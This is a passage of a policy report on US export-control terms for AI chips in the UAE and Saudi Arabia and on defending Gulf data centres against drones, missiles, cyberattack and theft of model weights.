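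In May 2025 the two governments agreed a framework for AI cooperation and announced the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said American companies would run its data centres. The UAE committed to matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. Early reports described a plan to sell the UAE up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with about 100,000 for G42, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). But G42's first permission, in November 2025, covered at most 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*.

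The present terms come from a BIS rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), which took effect on 10 July 2026. BIS moved the UAE out of US export-control groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries of concern for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles, and into A:5 with close US allies. Buyers in A:5 countries can normally get AI chips without a licence, and can obtain some military and dual-use goods under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). In the UAE, BIS limited both benefits to a list of approved buyers.

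| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | STA? | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | No end date |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No end date |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | |
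| Everyone else, including state-owned companies | Only with BIS approval | Only with BIS approval | |

G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by April 2027 or apply to stay on the list. The rule doesn't define a US company, so it is unclear whether G42 would have to move its headquarters, accept an American parent or change its shareholders. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring. BIS can extend the deadline by issuing a notice.

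If G42 became American, its buildings would be American property, but the July rule, unlike the reflagging of Kuwait's tankers, contains no decision to protect them.

### What the host gives

Dropping Chinese suppliers is probably the hardest concession for a host to reverse. G42 can't easily reinstall the equipment it has removed, and it now depends on American firms for its chips and much of its software. The host also loses a bargaining tool. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and an article in War on the Rocks argues that this local alternative helped buyers press American providers on price and delivery dates.

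The matching investment is hard to measure. According to EnterpriseAM, Core42 is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. Stargate UAE alone, by contrast, should reach a gigawatt. MGX has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Whether a stake in an AI developer counts as matching a data centre depends on the May 2025 framework, because the July rule sets no ratio.

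American operators matter because whoever runs a data centre controls the administrator accounts and can cut off a customer, including the host's government. Sites with American operators get better terms under the July list, since their approval has no end date while G42's lasts 270 days. They can also use the STA licence exception to import security equipment such as thermal cameras. G42, which is building Stargate UAE, can't use it.

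The host must also prevent the diversion of chips to anyone the patron wanted to exclude. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the Emirati authorities. BIS judges companies that apply for the list partly on their compliance record, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. Officials can visit a site to confirm that the racks are where the buyer said they would be. These end-use checks catch smuggling, but a Chinese company can still rent computing time on chips that never move.

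BIS tried to close that gap in November 2026 with a new rule. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. That is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the operator later starts renting that much computing power to such a company, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them.

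This control also applies to the UAE's approved buyers. BIS had specified in July that buyers on the list remain subject to its end-use restrictions, and it made the new control one of them. G42 can therefore import chips without a licence but would need one to rent a large block of them to a Chinese company.

### What the patron gives

The patron permits chip purchases but doesn't promise to supply the chips. The July rule guarantees no quantity or delivery date, and Nvidia may serve other customers first. The rule also sets no maximum quantity and doesn't distinguish training from inference. A patron that followed the advice to keep frontier training out of the Gulf would have to add a restriction on training, because an approved American company can now fill a training cluster in Abu Dhabi without applying for a chip licence.

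For the host, a lasting status is worth more than a large one-off shipment because chips lose their importance so quickly. The UAE's status is lasting for the American companies and the government, but G42's lasts only 270 days, while going from project approval to running chips there takes about 22 months. A developer that relies on G42 as the buyer therefore has to start building before it knows whether the permission will last.

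The patron can also withdraw its side of the bargain more easily than the host can. The law exempts BIS rules of this kind from the usual public comment period, so BIS could remove the UAE from A:5 as quickly as it added it. Abu Dhabi would still have its delivered chips, and Washington would be unlikely to get them back. Keeping the chips gives the host some leverage, but less each year as they age.

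The military benefits may matter as much as the chips. The Emirati armed forces can now use STA, and BIS has lifted several restrictions on missile and drone technology. These changes help the UAE defend itself, but they do not commit the United States to defend it.

### Saudi Arabia's weaker terms

Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, initially received the same allowance as the UAE's G42, with permission on 19 November 2025 to buy 35,000 GB300 chips. Hours earlier it had announced plans to buy 600,000, so the approval covered less than 6% of the planned purchase. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a programme of about 27,000 chips, with larger deployments planned from mid-2027 that will probably need further approvals.

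The July rule does not mention Saudi Arabia. Park describes the Saudi permission as a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, and says it "may be ephemeral". She thinks the UAE's older defence partnership and the presence of a BIS officer help to explain the difference in treatment, since it isn't clear that Humain has similar oversight.

Park finds no public statement from Washington that Abu Dhabi got more because it gave up Huawei and Riyadh didn't. Emirati state funds also still invest in China, which weakens that explanation. The terms would be easier to compare if the two governments published the full agreements. For now, Saudi negotiators can reasonably ask for a standing status like the UAE's, and American negotiators can ask in return for an export control officer and an end to Huawei's role.

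### What the Nvidia affair and the new Congress have changed

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. The New York Times had reported that he was close to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, and that US officials believed she was passing information to Beijing. China denies this, and neither Huang nor Nvidia is accused of illegal exports, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

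For a Gulf negotiator, Megaspeed matters more than Huang's private life. A Malaysian subsidiary of the company bought at least $4.8 billion of Nvidia-based equipment between June 2024 and February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Probe Whether Nvidia's $26M in Contributions to Trump's Projects Influenced Approval* (2026). The Justice Department has opened a criminal case, and Megaspeed denies sending chips to China illegally. If the suspicions are right, a large and apparently ordinary cloud company got past the kind of checks the Gulf deals depend on.

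BIS released its rule on remote access four days after Huang resigned. Lawyers had long expected such a rule, so the scandal can't be the whole explanation. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American-headquartered companies. BIS considers these five countries an unacceptable diversion risk, and the commerce secretary can add others, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Singapore was not exempted, although it had signed the San Francisco Declaration on jointly protecting AI supply chains the day before the rule's release.

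The UAE kept its exception for approved buyers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The affair has so far left the July terms in place but tightened the rules on whom a Gulf data centre may serve.

Congress could change more. Democrats won control on 3 November and take over the committees in January. NPR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal* (2026) predicts that they will investigate what the administration knew about Huang. The executive branch controls export licences, so hearings can embarrass officials but can't cancel a licence. Legislation could go further, and Hancock reports a push to attach several chip-control bills to the annual defence act. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, also wants chip controls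 in the defence act. G42's permission runs out about three months after the new Congress convenes.

### Where the written terms stop

No document published so far commits the United States to defend the sites in return for the host's concessions. The July rule has no clause on guarding the sites, who would pay for their defence or what happens to the chips in a war. BIS couldn't have promised military protection, since it is an export office and does not command armed forces. The defence documents come from other parts of the government and don't refer to the chip deals.

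In the rule, BIS gives the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as one reason for the better status, which makes it easier for the UAE to get chips. Iran attacked data centres in the UAE during that war. The better status doesn't fund interceptors or oblige Washington to act after another strike, though an Emirati official might think it a fair reward.

The terms also do not cover model weights. The Biden administration wrote an export control on the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule containing it. The November rule removed that control, according to Holland & Knight. Whether a company may copy its best model to a server in Abu Dhabi now depends mostly on its own policy and its contracts. Thieves need only the weights, so an agreement that tracks every chip could still fail to protect a data centre's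 most valuable asset.

### The argument over building in the Gulf

A paper by Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and Tawil advised against relying on the Gulf. After Huang's resignation, Winter-Levy told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts, focus more on end-use checks and make fewer "splashy announcements". War on the Rocks supports the deals but warns that compliance can "look strict on paper yet fail in practice", for example if a contractor brings back banned suppliers.

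Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute and the advisory firm McLarty Associates, is more optimistic. He told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is making itself "an integral part of America's global compute footprint", able to serve regions that data centres in the United States can't reach well. He does not think the war is a reason to stop, and points out that Ukraine has built computing infrastructure under Russian attack. He also sees "a genuine lock-in effect" between the American cloud companies and the Gulf that makes a full reversal in Washington unlikely.

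Ukraine's experience is weak support for concentrating computing within range of Iran. Much of its government's data survived the invasion because officials moved it to cloud servers abroad in 2022, which is a good reason to keep backups in other countries. Ukraine also had no choice about its location, whereas an American company can choose between Abu Dhabi and Finland.

If American companies can't easily leave the Gulf, Abu Dhabi can count on chips after the next US election, but Washington may have to defend sites it would rather abandon. Soliman's case is fairly strong for inference workloads that the companies could move back to the United States, but Winter-Levy's caution looks wiser for training that couldn't be done elsewhere.

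The administration argues that the UAE has earned its status through military partnership and its commitment to stop diversion. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has defended the July rule as good for AI security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate. G42 did remove Huawei, which gives this view some support. But Core42 benefits directly from the rule, and it will take years of inspections to show whether the safeguards work.

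Critics also allege a conflict of interest. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42 and backs Aryam Investment 1, a vehicle that reportedly agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The parties signed four days before Trump's second inauguration. Senate Democrats alleged in June that the UAE had received a series of favourable decisions after investing, according to IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026). World Liberty calls any link to chip policy "100% false", and the White House denies a conflict.

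The order of events does not prove the allegation by itself. The November 2025 approvals gave Humain the same number of chips as G42 on the same day, which suggests that they had a wider purpose, although only the UAE then got the July status. The allegation still reduces the value of the deal, because a future administration that thinks its predecessor sold the terms will feel freer to cancel them. A host that wants its status to last therefore has a practical reason to keep its rulers' private investments away from the president's family.

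### Terms to seek

1. **Permitted work.** The patron should state whether the site may train frontier models and how large a cluster may grow before the two governments review the deal. The July rule leaves this open.

2. **Duration.** A host should ask for a permission that covers construction and the useful life of the first chips, with a notice period before withdrawal. Four or five years would be reasonable. The patron can shorten this for a company whose ownership it doesn't trust.

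3. **Graduated penalties.** If the patron can only cancel everything, it may overlook small violations to save the deal. War on the Rocks proposes automatic "snapbacks", which would cut a site's chip quota after a violation and restore it once inspectors confirm the fix.

4. **Inspection.** The contract should give inspectors access to the chips, the customer records and the access logs, and say how quickly an operator must report a missing rack or a suspicious customer.

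5. **Model weights.** Since export law no longer covers them, the owner should specify which models may enter the country, who may handle them and who holds the encryption keys. If someone outside the host holds the keys, the owner can lock the files remotely during a crisis.

6. **Paying for defence.** The operator could pay for strengthening the building and storing spare transformers, and the host for air defence over its territory. If the patron supplies interceptors or crews, the contract should say who pays for them and whether the site has any priority when they run short. South Korea, which pays roughly $1 billion a year towards American forces on its soil, offers a model for sharing the cost.

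7. **Chips in wartime.** The parties need to decide who can order a shutdown, whether the host may take over the machines, and whether destroyed chips count against its quota. Moving chips from the UAE to a third country is a re-export under American law and may need its own approval. A licence agreed in advance would let the owner evacuate them while the roads and ports are still open.

8. **Backup for the host.** The banks that lost service in March were customers of a company with data centres all over the world, but a government running its own servers may have nowhere to move its work. Estonia keeps copies of core databases in a Luxembourg data centre that local officials can't enter without its consent. EnterpriseAM reports that no Gulf state has such a "digital embassy" yet. A host could ask the patron for one as part of the price of its concessions.

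9. **Protection.** The host should ask for a written duty to consult within a fixed number of hours after an attack, and for a public statement of what the patron would do. If the patron refuses, the contract should say plainly that it includes no defence commitment, so that the operator and its insurers don't assume one.

10. **Disclosure.** Both governments should publish the main terms and any financial ties between the negotiators. In Washington, briefing both parties' committee leaders before signing would give the next Congress less reason to reopen the deal.

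## Defending the sites against drones and missiles

The defences have to cover much more than the chips, whoever pays for them. A large AI campus also has transformers, generators, cooling units, fuel tanks, water pipes and the fibre-optic cables that link it to its users. Much of this equipment stands outdoors, because transformers and cooling units have to release heat into the air.

A fairly small explosion can stop the whole site. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026), a report for the defence publisher Janes, cites the UAE defence ministry's figure of 50 kilograms for the warhead of the Shahed-136, Iran's best-known attack drone. A charge that size could easily wreck a transformer, though it won't flatten a hall as long as several football pitches. In 2013 gunmen with rifles disabled 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California by shooting holes that let the cooling oil drain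 out, and repairs took 27 days.

Losing the cooling shuts a site down even faster. A rack of AI chips overheats within minutes once the coolant stops, so the control system turns it off. If a few chips fail during training, the run can halt until engineers restart it from the last saved copy. Firefighting adds to the damage, as it did at the Amazon sites in March. More than six months later, Amazon had restored only five computing services in Abu Dhabi and five in Bahrain, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

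### The layers of a defence

Air defences work in layers so that each can stop some of what the others miss. If jamming diverts 30% of the drones, interceptors destroy 70% of the remainder, and guns destroy 75% of what is left, about 5% get through (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.25). These figures are invented, but they show how three unimpressive layers can make a good defence. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. However, they often share a radar, so a drone that the radar misses may get past all three.

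**Warning and tracking.** Iranian drones have been much harder to detect and shoot down than missiles, and have scored more than twice as many hits, according to JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank that favours close military ties with Israel. Infrared satellites can pick up the heat of a missile launch, but a Shahed weighs only about 200 kilograms and takes off from a rail on a pickup truck, which can then drive away.

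A Shahed flies at roughly 185 kilometres an hour, so it needs more than an hour and a half to cover 300 kilometres, while a ballistic missile needs only minutes. But the drone flies low, so the curve of the earth hides it from radar for most of that distance. A radar ten metres above the ground can't detect a drone flying at 50 metres until it is about 40 kilometres away, which leaves less than 15 minutes before it arrives. Ukraine has partly solved this with thousands of microphones on poles, which pick up engine noise and cost a few hundred dollars each. This is harder to do in the Gulf because most of the route from Iran to Abu Dhabi is over water.

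**Long-range interceptors.** The UAE has the American Patriot and THAAD systems and the South Korean M-SAM II. THAAD destroys ballistic missiles at high altitude and is useless against drones. Patriot can hit drones, and Ukraine at first used it against Shaheds, but the analyst Kelly Grieco told Middle East Eye that this was unsustainable because the interceptors were too expensive and too few.

**Guns and interceptor drones.** Ukraine turned to cheaper weapons such as the Gepard, a Cold War anti-aircraft gun on a vehicle, and to rapid-fire machine guns on transport planes. A gun with a range of four kilometres has about 80 seconds to fire at a Shahed flying straight towards it. If it needs ten seconds per drone, it can shoot down seven or eight, so stopping 40 that arrive together would take about six guns. Ukraine also flies small, cheap interceptor drones into Shaheds. These work well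 against the propeller-driven version but struggle to catch the faster jet-powered one.

**Jamming.** A jammer drowns out the satellite navigation signals that many drones follow, and it needs no ammunition. But a data centre doesn't move, so a drone can steer towards it with motion sensors and then find the building with a camera. JINSA also warns of drones that take commands through a fibre-optic thread, which makes them immune to jamming. The length of the thread limits their range to tens of kilometres, so an attacker targeting Abu Dhabi would have to launch them from somewhere nearby, such as a boat or a van, rather than from Iran.

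**Nets, walls and burial.** Security analysts told EnterpriseAM that jammers and nets are among the cheaper defences, while burial and systems like Israel's Iron Dome are among the more expensive. A net can catch a drone or set off its warhead a few metres short of a transformer. Ukraine's grid operator has also built concrete shelters over many of its large transformers. Neither nets nor shelters would do much against a ballistic missile such as Iran's Qiam, which the UAE says carries 640 kilograms of explosive. Blast walls stop fragments from one explosion destroying the neighbouring transformer. Cooling units are difficult to enclose because they need airflow.

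Burying the halls protects the chips, but the site still needs power lines, cooling units and cables at the surface, so an attack could shut it down. The owner would keep the most expensive equipment and could restart after repairing the damage at the surface.

Spare parts shorten the outage after a strike. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate revenue of nearly $200 million a month for a 100-megawatt site, or more than $6 million a day. A spare transformer costing several million dollars would pay for itself if it shortened an outage by a day or two.

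### What AI does in air defence

Computers have aimed anti-aircraft guns since the Second World War. In the summer of 1944 Britain used radar, an electronic aiming computer and shells that exploded near their targets against German V-1 flying bombs. In their first week on the coast the guns destroyed 17% of the bombs that came within reach, and by the end of August they were destroying 74%.

None of that needed machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, and much of today's automation doesn't either. Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will land and doesn't fire if the rocket is heading for open ground. For decades, Patriot has been able to select targets and fire automatically. In 2003 a Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members.

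Machine learning is most useful in detection, for telling drones from birds or motorcycles by their shape, movement or sound. It also helps some interceptor drones stay on target over the last few hundred metres, after jamming has cut the link to the pilot.

Telling decoys from armed drones is harder. Russia adds cheap foam and plywood decoys to its raids, and software can compare speed, radar echo and sound to guess which drones are armed. Shooting at a decoy wastes an interceptor, but ignoring an armed drone may mean losing a transformer, so a cautious crew will still fire at most of what it detects.

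Software also proposes which weapon should fire at which target, a calculation that becomes too much for a human crew when dozens of drones arrive together. The evidence that it does this well comes mostly from the companies that make it. Anduril, an American defence company, says its Lattice software lets one operator manage many sensors and weapons. Companies seldom publish how often their software misses a drone or raises a false alarm, and a demonstration on a test range is weak evidence of how the software would perform in a night raid over a city. Buyers should ask for results from real raids, including how many drones the software missed.

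### The official record in 2026

For the first ten days of the war, the UAE published how many drones it detected and how many fell on its territory. Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 8 ballistic missiles, 26 UAVs* (2026) gives the figures to 10 March. Bahrain published a similar breakdown at least once, in The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Successfully Intercepts Iranian Missiles and Drones* (2026).

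| Country and period | Drones | Came down inside the country | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, 28 February to 3 March | 812 | 57 | 7% |
| UAE, 28 February to 10 March | 1,475 | 90 | 6% |
| UAE, 10 March alone | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Bahrain, from 28 February (count undated) | 124 | 36 | 29% |

Between 3 and 10 March, 33 of the 663 drones that the UAE detected (5%) came down inside the country. The rate on 10 March was five times as high, so an average can hide very bad days. Bahrain's defences did much worse than the UAE's against drones, and also let 10 of 75 missiles through.

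The UAE's reported interception rate for ballistic missiles depends on which missiles are counted. By 10 March the UAE had detected 262 and destroyed 241, while 19 fell into the sea and two hit land. Binnie puts the interception rate at 95%, but 241 out of 262 is 92%, or 99% if the missiles that fell into the sea are left out.

The ministry then stopped giving breakdowns and replaced "detected" with "engaged", which covers misses as well as hits. An expert quoted in Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026) suggested "operational security" as the reason. Precise figures would help Iran work out what gets through, but they would also help companies decide whether to build there.

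By 4 May the UAE had engaged 549 ballistic missiles, 29 cruise missiles and 2,260 drones, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تعاملت مع 12 صاروخاً باليستياً و3 صواريخ جوالة* (2026). The latest total, in Khaleej Times' *Armed Forces honoured* (2026), is 705 ballistic missiles, 37 cruise missiles and 2,875 drones intercepted, but the government didn't specify which dates it covers. Bahrain claimed 188 missiles and 468 drones by 6 April, according to Arab Times' *Bahrain intercepted a total of 188 missiles and 468 Drones* (2026), but didn't say how many Iran had launched. On 15 November its military reported only that it had destroyed "several" aerial attacks that day, according to WAM's *Bahrain Defence Force intercepts, destroys several Iranian aerial attacks* (2026).

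CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says it is unclear whether the Gulf states' counts include American interceptions, but that they probably do because the totals are so high. CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East, reported on 5 June that its forces had shot down Iranian missiles and drones heading for the Strait of Hormuz and Gulf countries. The published rates may therefore reflect the combined results of Gulf and American defences, and a host planning to defend a data centre alone should expect to intercept a smaller share.

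A drone that "fell within the country's territory" may have landed in empty desert, so the share that hit a target is lower than the table suggests. But an interception can still do harm. A UAE military spokesman said that debris from interceptions had caused most of the damage and injuries, according to Fakti's *UAE registers 186 ballistic missiles and 8 cruise missiles fired at country*. Defenders therefore want to destroy drones before they are over the transformers.

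*Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent of Houthi missiles* (Harding, 2026) cites an intelligence assessment given to The National that counts 252 interceptions in 278 attacks over five months, mainly by the Houthis in Yemen. That 91% rate is close to the UAE's early figures, but it is only a rough check, and the count isn't official.

### What each shot costs

Prices vary with the contract and the year, and outsiders can only estimate what Iran pays to build a drone.

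| Weapon | Rough price each | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136 attack drone | $20,000–50,000 | Attack |
| Interceptor drone | $2,000–15,000 | Slow drones |
| Laser-guided rocket (APKWS) | $25,000–40,000 | Drones |
| Newest Patriot interceptor (PAC-3 MSE) | about $4 million | Ballistic and cruise missiles |
| THAAD interceptor | about $13 million | Ballistic missiles |

Forty Shahed drones at $35,000 each would cost Iran $1.4 million. Firing two $15,000 interceptor drones at each Shahed would cost the defender $1.2 million, while firing two Patriots at each would cost $320 million. According to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, Iran's method includes waves of drones that disrupt infrastructure and force defenders to use up costly interceptors.

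The defender should also compare the price of a shot with the damage it prevents. Hindustan Times reports an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt of AI computing. If a $4 million interceptor prevents a month's outage at a 100-megawatt site, it saves nearly $200 million in revenue, so the owner would want the military to fire every time. The shortage of interceptors is a bigger problem than their price.

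Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025 to all its customers. If the UAE fired two interceptors at each of the 705 ballistic missiles in its November total, it used about 1,400, though some would have been THAAD or M-SAM II rounds. Lockheed has agreed with the Pentagon to raise production to 2,000 a year, but that will take several years.

In March the UAE said it had enough munitions to keep going for an extended period, though it would probably have said so even if stocks were low. JINSA's Ari Cicurel was less confident. He said in Fox News that the defences had held but that "the trajectory is moving in the wrong direction". He wanted more effort to destroy launchers and drones before they could be used, which saves interceptors but means attacking Iran.

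### Forty drones, one site or five

If each drone has a probability p of getting through, and the drones succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n drones gets through is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each drone has a 5% chance of hitting, a site attacked by 40 drones has an 87% chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If the owner spreads the same computing over five sites and the attacker sends eight drones to each, each site has a 34% chance of at least one hit. The chance that all five are hit is about 0.4%, or (1 − 0.95⁸)⁵.

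| Chance that each drone gets through | One site, 40 drones: at least one hit | Five sites, eight drones each: a given site hit | All five hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 34% | 0.4% |
| 6.1% (UAE to 10 March) | 92% | 40% | 1% |
| 29% (Bahrain, early count) | over 99% | 94% | 72% |

Spreading out doesn't reduce the average number of hits. On average, two of the 40 drones still get through, and the chance of at least one hit is still 87%. But if the defences are good, spreading out makes a total loss very unlikely. At Bahrain's early interception rate, even five sites would probably all be hit.

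With better interception alone, the defence would need a 99.7% chance of stopping each drone to bring the chance of any hit from a 40-drone attack down to 10%.

Instead of dividing the drones evenly, the attacker could send all 40 at one of the five sites, with an 87% chance of hitting it. The owner would lose at most a fifth of its capacity, but it can't know in advance which site will be attacked. If it takes six guns to deal with 40 drones, every site therefore needs six, and the total rises from six to thirty. Some of that equipment can move between sites, but not in the 15 minutes of warning a radar might give.

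A fixed 5% also overstates how well the defence would do in a large raid. In October 2024 Iran coordinated its ballistic missile launches so that Israel could not reload in time, according to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025). Iran hit Israel with 44 or 45 missiles, compared with nine in its attack that April. Forty drones is not a large raid by current standards, since Russia has routinely launched about 700 drones and missiles in a day. An attacker that can overwhelm one well-defended site may therefore find it easier to overwhelm five lightly defended ones.

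### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE seems to have drawn similar conclusions. The scattered sites that Reuters reported in September, citing unnamed sources, would probably replace a single five-gigawatt campus of 26 square kilometres.

Officials are considering putting some buildings underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors, jammers, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

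Backup power and cooling are probably the best value, because they protect the parts that fail first. Data centres inside the UAE's mountains would be well protected from bombs, and keeping military data there would separate it from bank and hospital data. But the mountains are in the north and northeast, and those in Ras Al Khaimah are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so drones and missiles would reach the power lines and cooling units outside sooner.

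Stargate UAE, the first phase, is due to stay at its current site, with some changes to protect it from air attack. It will be the most valuable part of the project for the next few years. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has already attacked. The base's air defences may help protect the site, but in a renewed war Iran would fire at the area even if the site were not there.

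As with data centres in different countries, spreading computing across several sites helps only if the undamaged sites have spare capacity to take over the work. If a single training run used all the sites, damage to one might halt work at all of them.

### Who supplies, operates and pays

The UAE bought its Patriot, THAAD and M-SAM II batteries, and its own armed forces operate them. In 2011 it agreed to pay nearly $3.5 billion for two THAAD batteries and 96 interceptors. It still depends on the United States and South Korea for new missiles and on American satellites for early warning. Other countries have sent equipment during the war, including Rapid Sentry, a British short-range system that went to Kuwait in March (Barton, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*).

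Reuters doesn't identify who would supply, operate or pay for the defences in the redesign. The experts cited in Ynet's report on the Stargate threat thought the UAE might need dedicated air defences around the servers. Humain and G42 have promised to harden their sites but haven't given details. OpenAI, which the two governments had presented as the first tenant in Abu Dhabi, hadn't signed a lease by September, so it may not yet have accepted any share of the cost. Winter-Levy told EnterpriseAM that hardening is possible but expensive, and that it makes the economics of building in the Gulf look "much more challenging".

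A reasonable division would have the company pay for passive defences such as nets, walls, shelters and spare parts. The state is normally responsible for firing weapons or jamming radio signals near an airport, and for any falling debris. The company and the state could share responsibility for short-range defences. Ukraine has begun letting companies that run critical infrastructure form their own air defence teams under air force command. A Gulf state could do the same if it trusted a foreign company's guards with guns and interceptor drones.

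### Data centres, cities, bases and power plants

American air defence planners rank places by how critical they are, how vulnerable they are, and how likely an enemy is to attack them. They then work out how many they can defend, which is always fewer than they have ranked. An AI campus is highly vulnerable and, in the Gulf, at high risk of attack. How critical it is depends on the work it does. If customers can move to another region within days, the campus should rank well below a city. By 4 May the Iranian attacks had killed 13 people in the UAE and injured 227.

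Power and desalination plants should usually get interceptors before a data centre does. Gulf cities get most of their drinking water from desalination, and a data centre can't run for long without electricity. Guarding a power station therefore also helps keep the data centre running, but interceptors at the data centre protect the power station only if the two are close together.

A Patriot battery can protect an area many kilometres wide, so a campus near a defended city or base may get some cover without taking it from others. The single Abu Dhabi site has this advantage, which the redesign could lose. Scattered sites outside existing cover would have to compete for scarce batteries or rely on short-range weapons, which would leave them open to ballistic missiles.

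For now, scarce interceptors are best used to defend cities, bases and power plants. For data centres, the owners and the host country should buy additional guns, interceptor drones, nets and spares. This would change if a site ran hospital or military systems that couldn't be moved elsewhere, or if the patron's own AI development depended on the site.

The patron has the same problem on a larger scale. In 2025 the United States moved Patriot batteries from South Korea to the Middle East for several months. If Washington promised batteries to every partner with an AI campus, it would have to take more of them from existing treaty allies.

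## Defending the sites against cyberattack and theft

Interceptors and nets cannot stop an intruder on the site's network. The victim may take months to find the intruder and may then keep quiet, because an announcement would frighten customers and reveal to the intruder how much the defenders know.

### What an intruder can do

A model's weights are the most valuable thing to steal, and a site that answers customers' questions needs a copy of them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit a second could carry away in a little over two hours. Limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to ten megabits a second would stretch the theft to more than nine days, giving the defenders a better chance of noticing. But the site can't set the limit too low, because it has to send out answers all day.

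A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so they are only as safe as the least secure site that holds them. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth among AI security priorities and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so even an administrator with full control of the server can't read them. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security testing.

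An intruder could also spoil a training run without stopping it. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The United States and Israel are widely suspected of the attack, but neither has officially admitted to it. Developers are used to training runs going wrong, so they might spend weeks looking for a bug in their own code, which would help a rival trying to delay an ally's frontier project.

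Cooling is easier to attack because it depends on ordinary industrial controllers, some of them outside the site's fence. In November 2023 hackers from Iran's IRGC broke into a controller at a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff had to run the system by hand, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). The same report describes how the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon stayed inside a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for ten months, and inside some other American networks for at least five years. Most water utilities that serve the big American data centre clusters have very few IT staff. A host's utilities are unlikely to be much better defended than these American ones unless somebody has paid for it.

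### What the patron can offer

**Shared intelligence.** A patron's spies may learn of a planned intrusion long before the site's operator could. According to *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026), US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, already exchanges information with more than a hundred companies in a voluntary programme. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked better sharing second, behind a national deterrence strategy. Sharing works less well abroad, because the most useful warnings are often classified and many of the people who would need to act on them are foreigners without an American security clearance.

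Cyber Command also runs **hunt forward** missions, in which its teams search a country's networks for intruders at that government's invitation. Its second mission in Latvia lasted three months and ended in spring 2023. The Americans worked with Latvia's cyber emergency team and the Canadian military. They found and analysed malware and learned more about how the adversary operates, according to C4ISRNET's *US cyber team unearths malware during hunt forward mission in Latvia* (2023). The command's announcement did not identify the malware or the people behind it, so outsiders can't judge how serious the find was.

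Albania is the closer parallel for a Gulf host because it invited an American team after two Iranian cyberattacks. The team again stayed for three months and gave its technical findings to the Albanian government. Such teams need the host's permission to share their findings with American agencies or companies, according to Potomac Officers Club's *US Cyber National Mission Force Conducts Threat Detection Activity With Albania*.

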